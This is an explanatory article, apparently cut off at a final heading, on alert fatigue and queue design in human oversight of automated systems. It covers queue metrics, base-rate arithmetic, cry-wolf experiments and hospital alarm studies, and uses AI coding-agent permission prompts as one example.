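# Alert fatigue and queue design in human oversight of automated systems

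## What is an alert queue, and what does it mean for a request to expire?

Hospitals, security teams and software companies run many automated systems under human supervision. A person cannot follow everything such a system does, so the system flags certain events for attention. An alert queue is the collection of flagged events waiting for the operator, the person whose job is to respond to them. It may be a list on a screen, but it is often less orderly, such as a series of pop-up windows or several bedside monitors sounding in different rooms.

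This kind of oversight depends on the operator looking at the items and judging them. In most hospital studies of drug warnings since the early 2000s, doctors dismissed the majority of the warnings their software showed them, which gives reason to doubt that operators do this. The problem is usually called alert fatigue. People now have the same worry about AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves and stop at some steps to ask for a person's permission.

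### Alerts and requests

An alert gives a person information but does not pause the process being monitored. For example, a bedside monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate crosses a limit, but the patient's condition continues to develop whether or not a nurse comes.

A request holds up an action until someone decides. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. In Manual mode, it pauses before certain actions and displays a prompt showing its next step and the user's options. Until recently, most users worked this way. According to Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on most plans would start in a different setting from 14 August 2026. In that setting, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into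 acceptable and unacceptable ones) checks each action and the prompts disappear. The example therefore applies to users who have set the agent to ask.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alert in hospital prescribing software. Active alerts block the screen until the doctor clicks a button or types a reason, while passive alerts appear as text beside the order and require no response. Active alerts work much like requests, even though they are called alerts.

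Xie, Liu and He (2026) distinguish software alerts from monitor alarms in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. They write that a rule or predictive model generates an alert, a sensor reading or technical fault sets off an alarm, and staff respond to the two differently. Figures on dismissed drug warnings are therefore a poor guide to how nurses respond to monitor alarms.

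### From detection to outcome

Suppose a coding agent is set to ask permission before certain actions, including deletions. When it is about to delete a folder, the software creates an item that describes the command and records the time. The item goes into a queue with anything else waiting for the operator.

The operator may approve or reject a request. For an alert, the operator may act on the warning or dismiss it and carry on, which hospital researchers call an override. The system may also withdraw an item that no longer needs an answer. For example, it may withdraw an agent's request when the user cancels the task, or stop a heart monitor's alarm when the patient's heart rate returns to normal.

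A request expires when its waiting time ends without an answer from the operator. The system then applies a default that whoever designed or configured it chose in advance. The default can be to block the action, let it proceed, keep it waiting or pass the request to someone else.

An expired request has the same practical result as a rejection if the default is to block the action, and as an approval if the default is to proceed. Someone who counts only which actions ran will therefore mistake expiries for decisions. An expiry also does not show why the operator did not respond, since they may never have seen the request or may have read it and been unable to decide.

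### Measuring what happens in the queue

Several rates describe a queue, and people often confuse them. A hypothetical week shows how they differ. An agent sends 200 requests, 10 of which would do harm if they went ahead. The operator approves 135 requests and rejects 15, and the other 50 expire unseen. The 150 answered requests include six of the harmful ones, and the operator rejects three of those.

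| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Items answered before expiry, as a share of all items | 150 of 200, or 75% |
| Approval rate | Requests approved, as a share of requests answered | 135 of 150, or 90% |
| Precision | Items that warrant intervention, as a share of all items | 10 of 200, or 5% |
| Catch rate | Harmful requests rejected, as a share of harmful requests shown to the operator | 3 of 6, or 50% |

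Because 95% of these requests were harmless, a flawless operator who answered every one would have approved 95%, so an approval rate of 90% does not show that the operator was lax. The catch rate is closer to what most people want to know about oversight, but it is the hardest of the four to obtain because an ordinary log does not record which requests were harmful. It also leaves out requests that expired. The operator stopped only three of the ten harmful requests and approved three. The other four expired, and what happened to them depends on the default.

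The override rate, the share of alerts that operators dismiss, depends heavily on how an override is defined. Park and colleagues reviewed 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The software logged 182 of them as not overridden because the physician had changed or dropped the order after the alert appeared. But patients' records showed that many physicians had later entered the same prescription again. When the reviewers counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, only 27 of the 382 alerts still counted as not overridden.

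These alerts were passive, so the order stayed unchanged whether a physician read the warning and disagreed with it or never noticed it. Data from such a system can't distinguish an override from a failure to respond.

### Why a good detector can fill a queue with false alerts

Precision tends to be low in alert queues, and poor engineering need not be the reason. Take a detector that catches 95% of harmful events and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose that 1 event in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 events there are then 100 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The detector flags 95 of the harmful events. It also flags 5% of the harmless events, which comes to 4,995. The queue receives 5,090 alerts in all, and its precision is

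95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019, or about 1.9%.

The general form is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write *b* for the base rate (the share of all events that are harmful), *d* for the share of harmful events that the detector flags, and *f* for the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

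When harm is rare, *b* is tiny and 1 − *b* is almost 1, so false alerts far outnumber true ones unless *f* is tiny too. Better detection barely helps, since catching every harmful event would raise precision in the example only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could flag at most about 1 in 1,050 harmless events, about a fiftieth as many as it flags now.

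The detector is still useful. A flagged event is nearly nineteen times as likely to be harmful as an event picked at random, and only 5 of the 94,910 events it let pass are harmful. But at one minute per alert, an operator needs about 85 hours to work through the queue and find the 95 harmful events in it.

Axelsson (1999) brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

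He then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. If it caught 70% of break-ins, that share would fall only to about 58%, so here too it depends mostly on the false alarm rate. With 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, the share would be about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would still care when the alarm went off. His expectation was an opinion about people, and he acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the arithmetic does not depend on either.

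This also happens outside computing. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) had already made the same point about devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Collisions are so rare in ordinary driving that even a sensitive system with few false alarms per mile will give mostly false warnings.

Precision can be lower for requests than for alerts. An agent that asks before every command of a certain type does not select the suspicious ones, so the queue's precision equals the base rate of harmful commands. If 1 such command in 1,000 is harmful, precision is 0.1%.

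Studies also differ in what they count as a true alert. An alert can be correct and still call for no action, as when software warns of an interaction between two drugs that the patient has taken together for years without trouble. Some studies therefore count only actionable alerts, those that correctly report a condition needing intervention or consultation. Park and colleagues similarly counted an alert as relevant only if it suited the particular patient and helped the physician with the order, and 28 of their 382 alerts (7.3%) met that test. Precision figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies applied the same test.

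### What "alert fatigue" means

Given queues like these, operators unsurprisingly dismiss many alerts. It is harder to say whether fatigue is the reason, partly because writers use the term to mean different things.

Definitions of alert fatigue differ on whether it is a behaviour or a mental state. The systematic review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of it as a physician's declining responsiveness to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it, which a researcher could look for in several months of logs. *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* describes it as a mental state that results when alerts take up too much time and mental energy. Logs don't record mental states, so a researcher using this definition would have to ask the people who receive the alerts.

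In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) observe that alert fatigue is widely accepted as the explanation for high override rates, but they call the concept "poorly defined". They distinguish two mechanisms that the term can cover. One is cognitive overload, in which people have too much information and too little time to pick out what is relevant. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as the same person sees it repeatedly. The remedy for overload is fewer uninformative alerts or lighter work, whereas the remedy for desensitization is to retire old alerts or change their appearance so that they seem new.

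Many definitions mix these meanings. Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, include in alert fatigue both raised override rates and a mental shift from deliberate judgement to rules of thumb. Under such a definition, explaining a high override rate by alert fatigue is circular, because the high override rate is already part of what alert fatigue means.

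The literature on monitor alarms is no more settled. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described alarm fatigue only loosely or did not define it. In their working definition, repeated exposure to alarms leads to sensory overload and emotional strain, and then to reduced responsiveness. Of the 27 measurement methods they counted, 16 were questionnaires and six used observation or direct measurement, for example of response times. Two studies of alarm fatigue may therefore have measured quite different things.

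Interviews suggest that dismissing alerts and feeling fatigued by them do not always go together. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some described missing alerts altogether. Many recognised an alert from its title or layout and closed it at once, often without feeling fatigued by doing so. They consistently found ambiguous alerts tiring because these took effort to interpret. A quick dismissal can therefore reflect efficient recognition, and a long pause may reflect either careful thought or difficulty with bad wording. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times are not enough to measure alert fatigue. Their sample was small, and they had no usage data to compare with the doctors' accounts.

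Reviews of patient records support the same conclusion. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Where clinical reviewers checked the overrides, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. They judged at least 63.4% of overrides appropriate for drug-allergy alerts, but between 0% and 95% for drug-interaction alerts. That range is so wide that a hospital can learn almost nothing from the override rate alone about whether its doctors are being careless.

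Physicians in the Seoul study overrode 92.9% of the alerts, yet reviewers judged 92.4% of the physicians' responses appropriate, mostly because the alerts had deserved to be overridden. The override rate is high partly because Park and colleagues sampled 20 medications whose alerts physicians often overrode, and the appropriateness figure is less certain because the reviewers' initial agreement was weak. That figure is also poor evidence of how physicians handled relevant alerts. They overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, and because the system did not collect reasons, the records do not show whether they had weighed those warnings or missed them.

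## Why do people stop answering alerts that are mostly false?

People who have received many false alerts tend to respond to later ones more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the boy who cried wolf. There are at least four possible explanations for it.

Ignoring mostly false alerts may be a reasonable choice, because checking each one takes more effort than it is worth. The cause may instead be overload, or the desensitization described above, which psychologists call habituation. Or operators may look at every item and still miss the harmful ones because those are so rare. Each explanation implies a different pattern of behaviour.

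| Explanation | Responses get worse with | Responses recover with |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable choice | Lower precision or costlier checks | Higher precision, cheaper checks or higher stakes |
| Overload | More work, even at the same precision | Less work |
| Habituation | More repetitions, even at the same precision | A rest, or a signal that looks new |
| Poor detection of rare targets | A smaller share of harmful items | A larger share of harmful items |

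An operator who looks but misses problems can still answer every item, so poor detection would lower the catch rate while the response rate could stay at 100%.

### When an alert is worth checking

Write *p* for the precision of the alerts, *L* for the loss that an operator avoids by catching a true one, and *c* for the cost of checking one alert. Ignoring an alert costs *p* × *L* on average, and checking it costs *c*. Checking therefore pays when

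*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and missing a true alert leads to 60 minutes of repair work. The operator then saves time by ignoring alerts if their precision is below 2/60, or 3.3%. If the repair takes 1,000 minutes, that threshold drops to 0.2%. The detector in the previous section has a precision of 1.9%, which is between the two thresholds. Ignoring one of its alerts adds about 1.1 minutes of repair work on average in the first case, which is less than the check takes, but about 19 minutes in the second, where ignoring alerts would be a serious mistake. Perhaps 1 in 1,000 of an agent's requests is harmful, so a two-minute check of each request saves time only if a harmful command would take more than 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, to repair.

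The rule assumes that a check always reveals the truth in time to prevent the loss. If checks catch only half of the harmful events, the threshold doubles. The rule also assumes that the person who spends time on checks is the one who bears the loss. If a patient or an employer bears it instead, the operator may skip checks that would be worthwhile when everyone's interests are counted. Finally, the operator has to know *p*, and in most jobs the only way to learn it is to check, so an operator who has stopped checking will not notice that the detector has improved.

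Operators have no way to check some alerts, so they can only act on them or ignore them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give the examples of a remote smoke detector and an icing warning in a cockpit. If acting on a false alert is exactly as bad as ignoring a true one, the best policy is to act on every alert when more than half of them are true, and to ignore them all when fewer than half are.

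### Experiments on ignored alarms

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) reports an early body of experiments. Breznitz started with a simple threat and gradually complicated the situation, varying the pace of the warnings and the probability of the threat. He also tried to restore the warnings' credibility by explaining what had caused the false ones. Because he studied fear and self-protection as well as task performance, his work is a less direct guide to how people answer a queue than the experiments that followed.

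In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people doing a tracking task responded to warnings of varying precision. Bonuses and penalties rewarded both accurate tracking and fast responses to warnings. People responded quickly when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low precision, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, which an average would have hidden. According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were fast at a precision of 39% and above, and most were slow at 25%, the lowest level tested. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies "essentially optimal" given the rewards, though they described the experiment as preliminary.

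In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also differed in urgency, from green lights with mild sounds to red lights with urgent ones. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. For example, a student whose alarms were true a quarter of the time responded to roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% or so of students responded to all alarms or to none.

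Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms can lead to more mistakes than ignoring every alarm. Suppose 25% of alarms are true and a person cannot tell which. Ignoring every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ellerby and Tunney, in *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, describe a general tendency to spread repeated choices across the options even when this lowers the total reward, and they cite research that treats matching as instinctive.

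In his dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) also reported on 138 students and gave the same shares. He added that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also changed response rates, but modestly.

### What happened when people could check

The most detailed test is the four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, with 256 students in all. Each student ran a simulated chemical plant. A detector checked the quality of each container and showed a green light or raised a red alarm, and the student had five seconds to send the container back or let it pass. Meanwhile, the student did mental arithmetic to order chemicals. A correct decision about a container earned two points, a wrong one lost two, and each correct order earned 1.5. Part of the students' pay depended on their points.

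Every group used the same detector, which caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% in one group to 81% in another, which raised the precision of the alarms from 10% to 90%. Before the main experiment, the students practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the detector's exact record.

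In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. By the second block of 100 containers, students whose alarms were 10% true responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were 70% or 90% true responded to nearly all. In the groups at 10%, 30% and 50%, the average response rates looked like almost perfect probability matching (responding to alarms about as often as they are true), but individual students' rates did not. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to every one.

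All-or-none responding was thus far more common here than among the students in the study by Bliss and colleagues. How common it is seems to depend on whether people can check the alarms. Manzey and colleagues cite a later review in which Bliss compared his own experiments and found that at most 12% of people responded this way when they could check alarms, but up to 52% did when they could not.

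The second experiment (80 students) added a button for inspecting the container. An inspection always showed correctly whether the alarm was true, but it took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do arithmetic. Adding the button nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, no student ignored more than 90% of them, and most students inspected nearly every one. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms in that condition, compared with 82% when only 30% of the alarms were false, because more of them then acted without inspecting.

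Inspecting alarms reduced the number of orders students completed. The three groups with the lowest precision completed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 for their counterparts in the first experiment, a difference worth roughly 21 points. At 10% precision, a block contained only about four true alarms, and catching all four instead of ignoring them was worth 16 points. At 30%, there were about 14 true alarms, worth about 57 points. This rough comparison between different groups of students suggests that checking every alarm produced a large net gain at 30% precision and a small net loss at 10%.

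In their third experiment, with 60 students, Manzey and colleagues made inspections harder, so that a full check took about 14 seconds instead of eight. Students checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

Adding a third task in the fourth experiment (another 60 students) had a larger effect. At 10% precision, students now left most alarms unanswered, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 30% and 50% they still mostly checked, while at 70% they mostly sent the container back without checking.

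### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

An alert system also affects what people do when it is silent. In work published in 2001 and 2004, Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting on an alert, from reliance, which means taking no precautions because the system has reported nothing. In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed events mainly reduce reliance.

*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes the problem this creates for designers of aircraft collision warnings. Missing an impending collision is so dangerous that designers make the detector very sensitive. It then produces many false alarms, and pilots respond to its alarms less readily. Because the detector rarely misses a threat, pilots also stop looking at the underlying data themselves, so when it does miss one, they are likely to miss it too,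 especially the first time.

High compliance also disrupts other work, since a person who drops a task for a false alarm needs time to find their place again. In experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe found that aids with higher false alarm rates led to worse performance on people's other tasks. But Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, concluded that systems prone to misses harm performance, and that four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. Some extra false alarms may therefore be worth accepting if they prevent misses.

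The plant experiments give some support to Meyer's distinction. When nearly all green lights were correct, students without a check button trusted them regardless of how many red alarms were false. The only group in which some students stopped relying on green lights was the one where most green lights were wrong, and two of its ten students treated more than 90% of them as alarms. Students with a check button were much more sensitive to misses. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, they went from inspecting none of the green lights to inspecting about 40%. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, the same drop led them to inspect only about 9%.

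Researchers still disagree about how separate compliance and reliance are. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to settle this, and they cite work by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) in which false alarms affected both.

### Missing a rare target while looking for it

An operator who checks every alert can still fail to see what is wrong. Wolfe and colleagues studied this in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects. When they cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) point out in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* that people also become quicker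 to answer that no target is there when targets are rare.

Other laboratories have since found the effect with letters, road hazards, baggage images and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport security staff among the professionals affected.

The tendency to miss rare targets has proved hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It gave them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right, but it also led them to report more targets that were not there.

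The extra false reports suggest that the bursts mostly made people more willing to say "yes". That willingness should depend on how common targets are. If a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally bad, an ideal searcher says "yes" only when the evidence is more than (1 − *b*) / *b* times as likely with a target present as without one, where *b* is the prevalence. This ratio is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 99 at a prevalence of 1%. Part of the low-prevalence effect could therefore be a sensible adjustment, like ignoring low-precision alerts. This adjustment becomes a mistake when a miss is far worse than a false report, as when the target is a tumour or a weapon.

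Other results suggest that attention plays a role. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reviews eye-movement studies showing that searchers often never look directly at a rare target. When they do, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would be if such targets were common.

Dewis and colleagues then tested whether boredom was responsible. They analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays that contained a target, the 10% group reported more mind wandering than the 50% group. Once the researchers accounted for mind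 wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target.

The researchers still did not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, because several of their statistical models fitted almost equally well. They also observed mind wandering but did not cause it, so something else may have produced both the wandering and the misses. And people were slightly slower to answer "absent" when their minds wandered, whereas rare targets make people faster, so mind wandering is a poor explanation of that part of the effect.

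Mind-wandering also does not easily explain the results of experiments with two kinds of target in one task. A searcher whose mind has wandered should miss both kinds about equally, but searchers miss the rarer kind more often. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes several such findings and adds another. These findings also count against the idea that people see the rare target but press the wrong key from habit, an explanation of the kind Fleck and Mitroff raised in their 2007 paper *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

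*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect, which suggests that some misses reflect how people divide their effort. None of these studies tested people reading commands or drug warnings, so the size of the effect may be quite different there, although harmful items in such queues can be rarer than the 1% that Wolfe and colleagues used.

### Good judgement or failing attention?

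Habituation explains the alarm experiments poorly. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the gap between the low-precision and high-precision groups widened from the first block to the second. This would be expected if people were settling on a policy that suited their alarms, whereas repetition alone should have made every group respond less. In the second experiment, students ignored fewer alarms over time.

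Overload is harder to tell apart from reasonable choice, because a busy person gives up more by stopping to check. This raises *c*, so fewer checks are worthwhile under the rule. But students who could not keep up would have dropped alarms at every level of precision. In the fourth experiment, students rarely left alarms unanswered when precision was 30% or higher, and did so often only at 10%, where ignoring alarms did the least harm. They seem to have chosen fairly well which alarms to neglect.

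The students did not follow the rule exactly. Lengthening the check from eight seconds to 14 should have discouraged those whose alarms were true 10% of the time, because they had little to gain from checking, but most kept checking. The students were also inconsistent about risk. Those whose alarms were true 90% of the time often accepted a 10% chance of sending back a good container, while those whose alarms were true 10% of the time mostly refused a 10% chance of letting a faulty one pass, even though the scoring treated both errors alike.

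The students had been told that they were running a chemical plant, so they may have felt that a miss was worse than the points implied, which would make their behaviour reasonable. But a researcher who chooses *L* after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look reasonable. Probability matching is harder to justify this way, because for someone who cannot tell the alarms apart, responding to all of them or ignoring all of them is at least as good as a mixture, whatever the stakes.

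Researchers use students partly because experts are hard to recruit. In *Cry Wolf*, Roden (2020) mentions this problem in computer security and partly addresses it with a free web application. It contains 73 alerts based on real cases of "impossible travel", in which one account appears to log in from two places too far apart for the time between logins. Roden used the application to test whether the false alarm rate affects how well people sort true alerts from false ones. This task resembles an analyst's queue more closely than a simulated chemical plant does.

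The plant experiments were also simpler than real work, which probably changed the results. Responding to an alarm took only a couple of clicks, while real responses often take a lot of work, so Manzey and colleagues think they may have overestimated how readily people act on high-precision alarms. Equal penalties for both errors may have encouraged students to ignore more alarms than they would in a real plant. Checking also always showed whether an alarm was true, which a glance at a patient's chart may not.

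The lowest precision in any of these alarm experiments was 10%, about five times that of the detector in the previous section. Students were still willing to check alarms at 10%, but people may not be at 2%, or after a year on the job. In the first two experiments, each student worked through two blocks, which in the first experiment lasted about 13 minutes each. That is too short for the kind of habituation that might develop in a doctor who sees the same warning every day for months.

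## What happens to attention in workplaces with heavy alert streams?

Nurses, doctors and air traffic controllers work with alerts for years, and missing one can lead to a death. Researchers have filmed hospital wards, analysed software logs and interviewed staff to find out whether these workers also respond less when most alerts are false. The results are less consistent than those from the laboratory, partly because the researchers did not assign alerts at random.

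### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month, and the monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which comes to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

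Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm against the heart tracings and, where necessary, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. When pairs of them rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%, so the figure depends little on who did the judging. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal in most of the electrical leads, accounted for 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the rest were false too.

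False alarms made up 97% of alarms for ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers), 67% for asystole (no heartbeat) and 32% for ventricular fibrillation (a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping). A nurse who responds faster to a fibrillation alarm than to a bradycardia alarm may simply know how reliable each one is.

Many true alarms did not call for treatment either. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted at least 30 seconds, and guidelines advise against drug treatment for shorter ones. The 12 longer episodes were all life-threatening and occurred in six patients.

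Some of the alarms were avoidable. One patient's monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because the patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate just above the default limit of 130. The nurse did not raise the limit or silence the rhythm alarm, although both changes were possible.

Drew and colleagues did not record how nurses responded to the alarms, but they recount the death of a monitored patient, which the press reported in 2010. Several alarms for a low heart rate had sounded before the patient's cardiac arrest, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. The federal agency that investigated took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. But a missed alarm can have other causes, and researchers have to watch what nurses do to tell them apart.

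### Two video studies of nurses' response times

For their 2015 paper *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Half of the sessions were in intensive care and half on a general ward. For alarms that could signal a life-threatening condition and sounded while no clinician was in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They also counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient's monitor in the previous two hours.

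| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

Responses were slower after more nonactionable alarms, both in intensive care and on the ward. In intensive care, the whole distribution of response times shifted. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became slower, and some took over an hour. The data cover 647 alarms, only 27 of which were in the highest exposure category in intensive care, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

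The sample was also too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the patient's age and illness. The alarm count covered a single patient, so it reflects what a nurse could have learned about that patient's monitor, not everything the nurse heard that day. On the ward, 99% of alarms for clinical conditions were nonactionable. After 80 such alarms from one child, a nurse has good reason to expect that the next will need no action. The delay may therefore come from this expectation, tiredness or both.

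In a larger study at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, Bonafide's group then filmed 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours in 2014 and 2015. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. This time the researchers had enough data to consider many factors together. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time.

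The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) describes the figure of about ten minutes as a mean, while the hospital's own summary gives an average of seven minutes. Whatever the best overall figure, response times varied widely with the circumstances:

| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
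|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with a year or more |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min for other patients |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min without one |
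| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

Nurses treated some alarms differently from others. Bonafide's group suggested that nurses quickly and intuitively estimate how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and takes this as a sign that they were highly skilled at predicting which alarms mattered.

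Only 50 alarms were actionable, and the researchers identified them partly by whether staff intervened or consulted a colleague at the bedside. This method may make the nurses' responses look better than they were. A nurse who arrives within a minute can still find a low oxygen level and treat it, but after ten minutes the child may have recovered, and the alarm may not be counted as actionable. The reviewers also counted unwitnessed alarms that warranted help, but they had to judge those from the recordings.

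The difference between new and experienced nurses also has several possible explanations. Experienced nurses may have habituated to alarms over their careers, an effect that a short experiment could not detect. They may instead be better at recognising alarms that can wait, or new nurses may be more anxious about making a mistake.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two analyses may disagree partly because the later one adjusted for how many patients each nurse had. A nurse who is busy with another child will be slow to answer any alarm. If a monitor tended to produce many alarms at such times, the 2015 analysis would have attributed the delay to the alarms.

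The two studies also selected patients differently. In 2015, the researchers first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms, and the clearest increase in response times was in intensive care. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes the methods of the second study, which took place on one medical unit where almost all monitored patients were eligible. Its results therefore do not contradict the intensive care finding, but they do not fit well with the 2015 finding from the ward.

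MacMurchy and colleagues also defined a response more broadly, and stopped timing when a staff member entered the room or looked at the central monitoring screen at the nurses' station. If a nurse saw on that screen that a sensor had slipped and carried on with other work, this would count as a long delay under the 2015 definition but a quick response under the later one. If nurses more often check from a distance on patients with frequent alarms, the 2015 method would find an association even if their attention never declined. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the ward's overall median response time in 2015 was 9.8 minutes, much the same as the later figure.

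The 2017 analysis may also have removed some of the effect it was meant to measure. One of its factors was whether an earlier alarm had needed intervention, and responses were about twice as fast when one had. A nurse who has heard only nonactionable alarms from a patient has not had an earlier alarm that needed intervention. That factor could therefore account for part of any cry-wolf effect, leaving little for the count of nonactionable alarms to explain. Bonafide and colleagues had suspected in 2015 that a real emergency would speed up later responses to the same patient, but they had too few emergencies to test this.

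Together, the two studies are only weak evidence that a run of false alarms by itself slows nurses down. They are better evidence that nurses respond to what they know about the patient and the type of alarm, and that many alarms go unanswered for a long time.

### Alarms that end before anyone arrives

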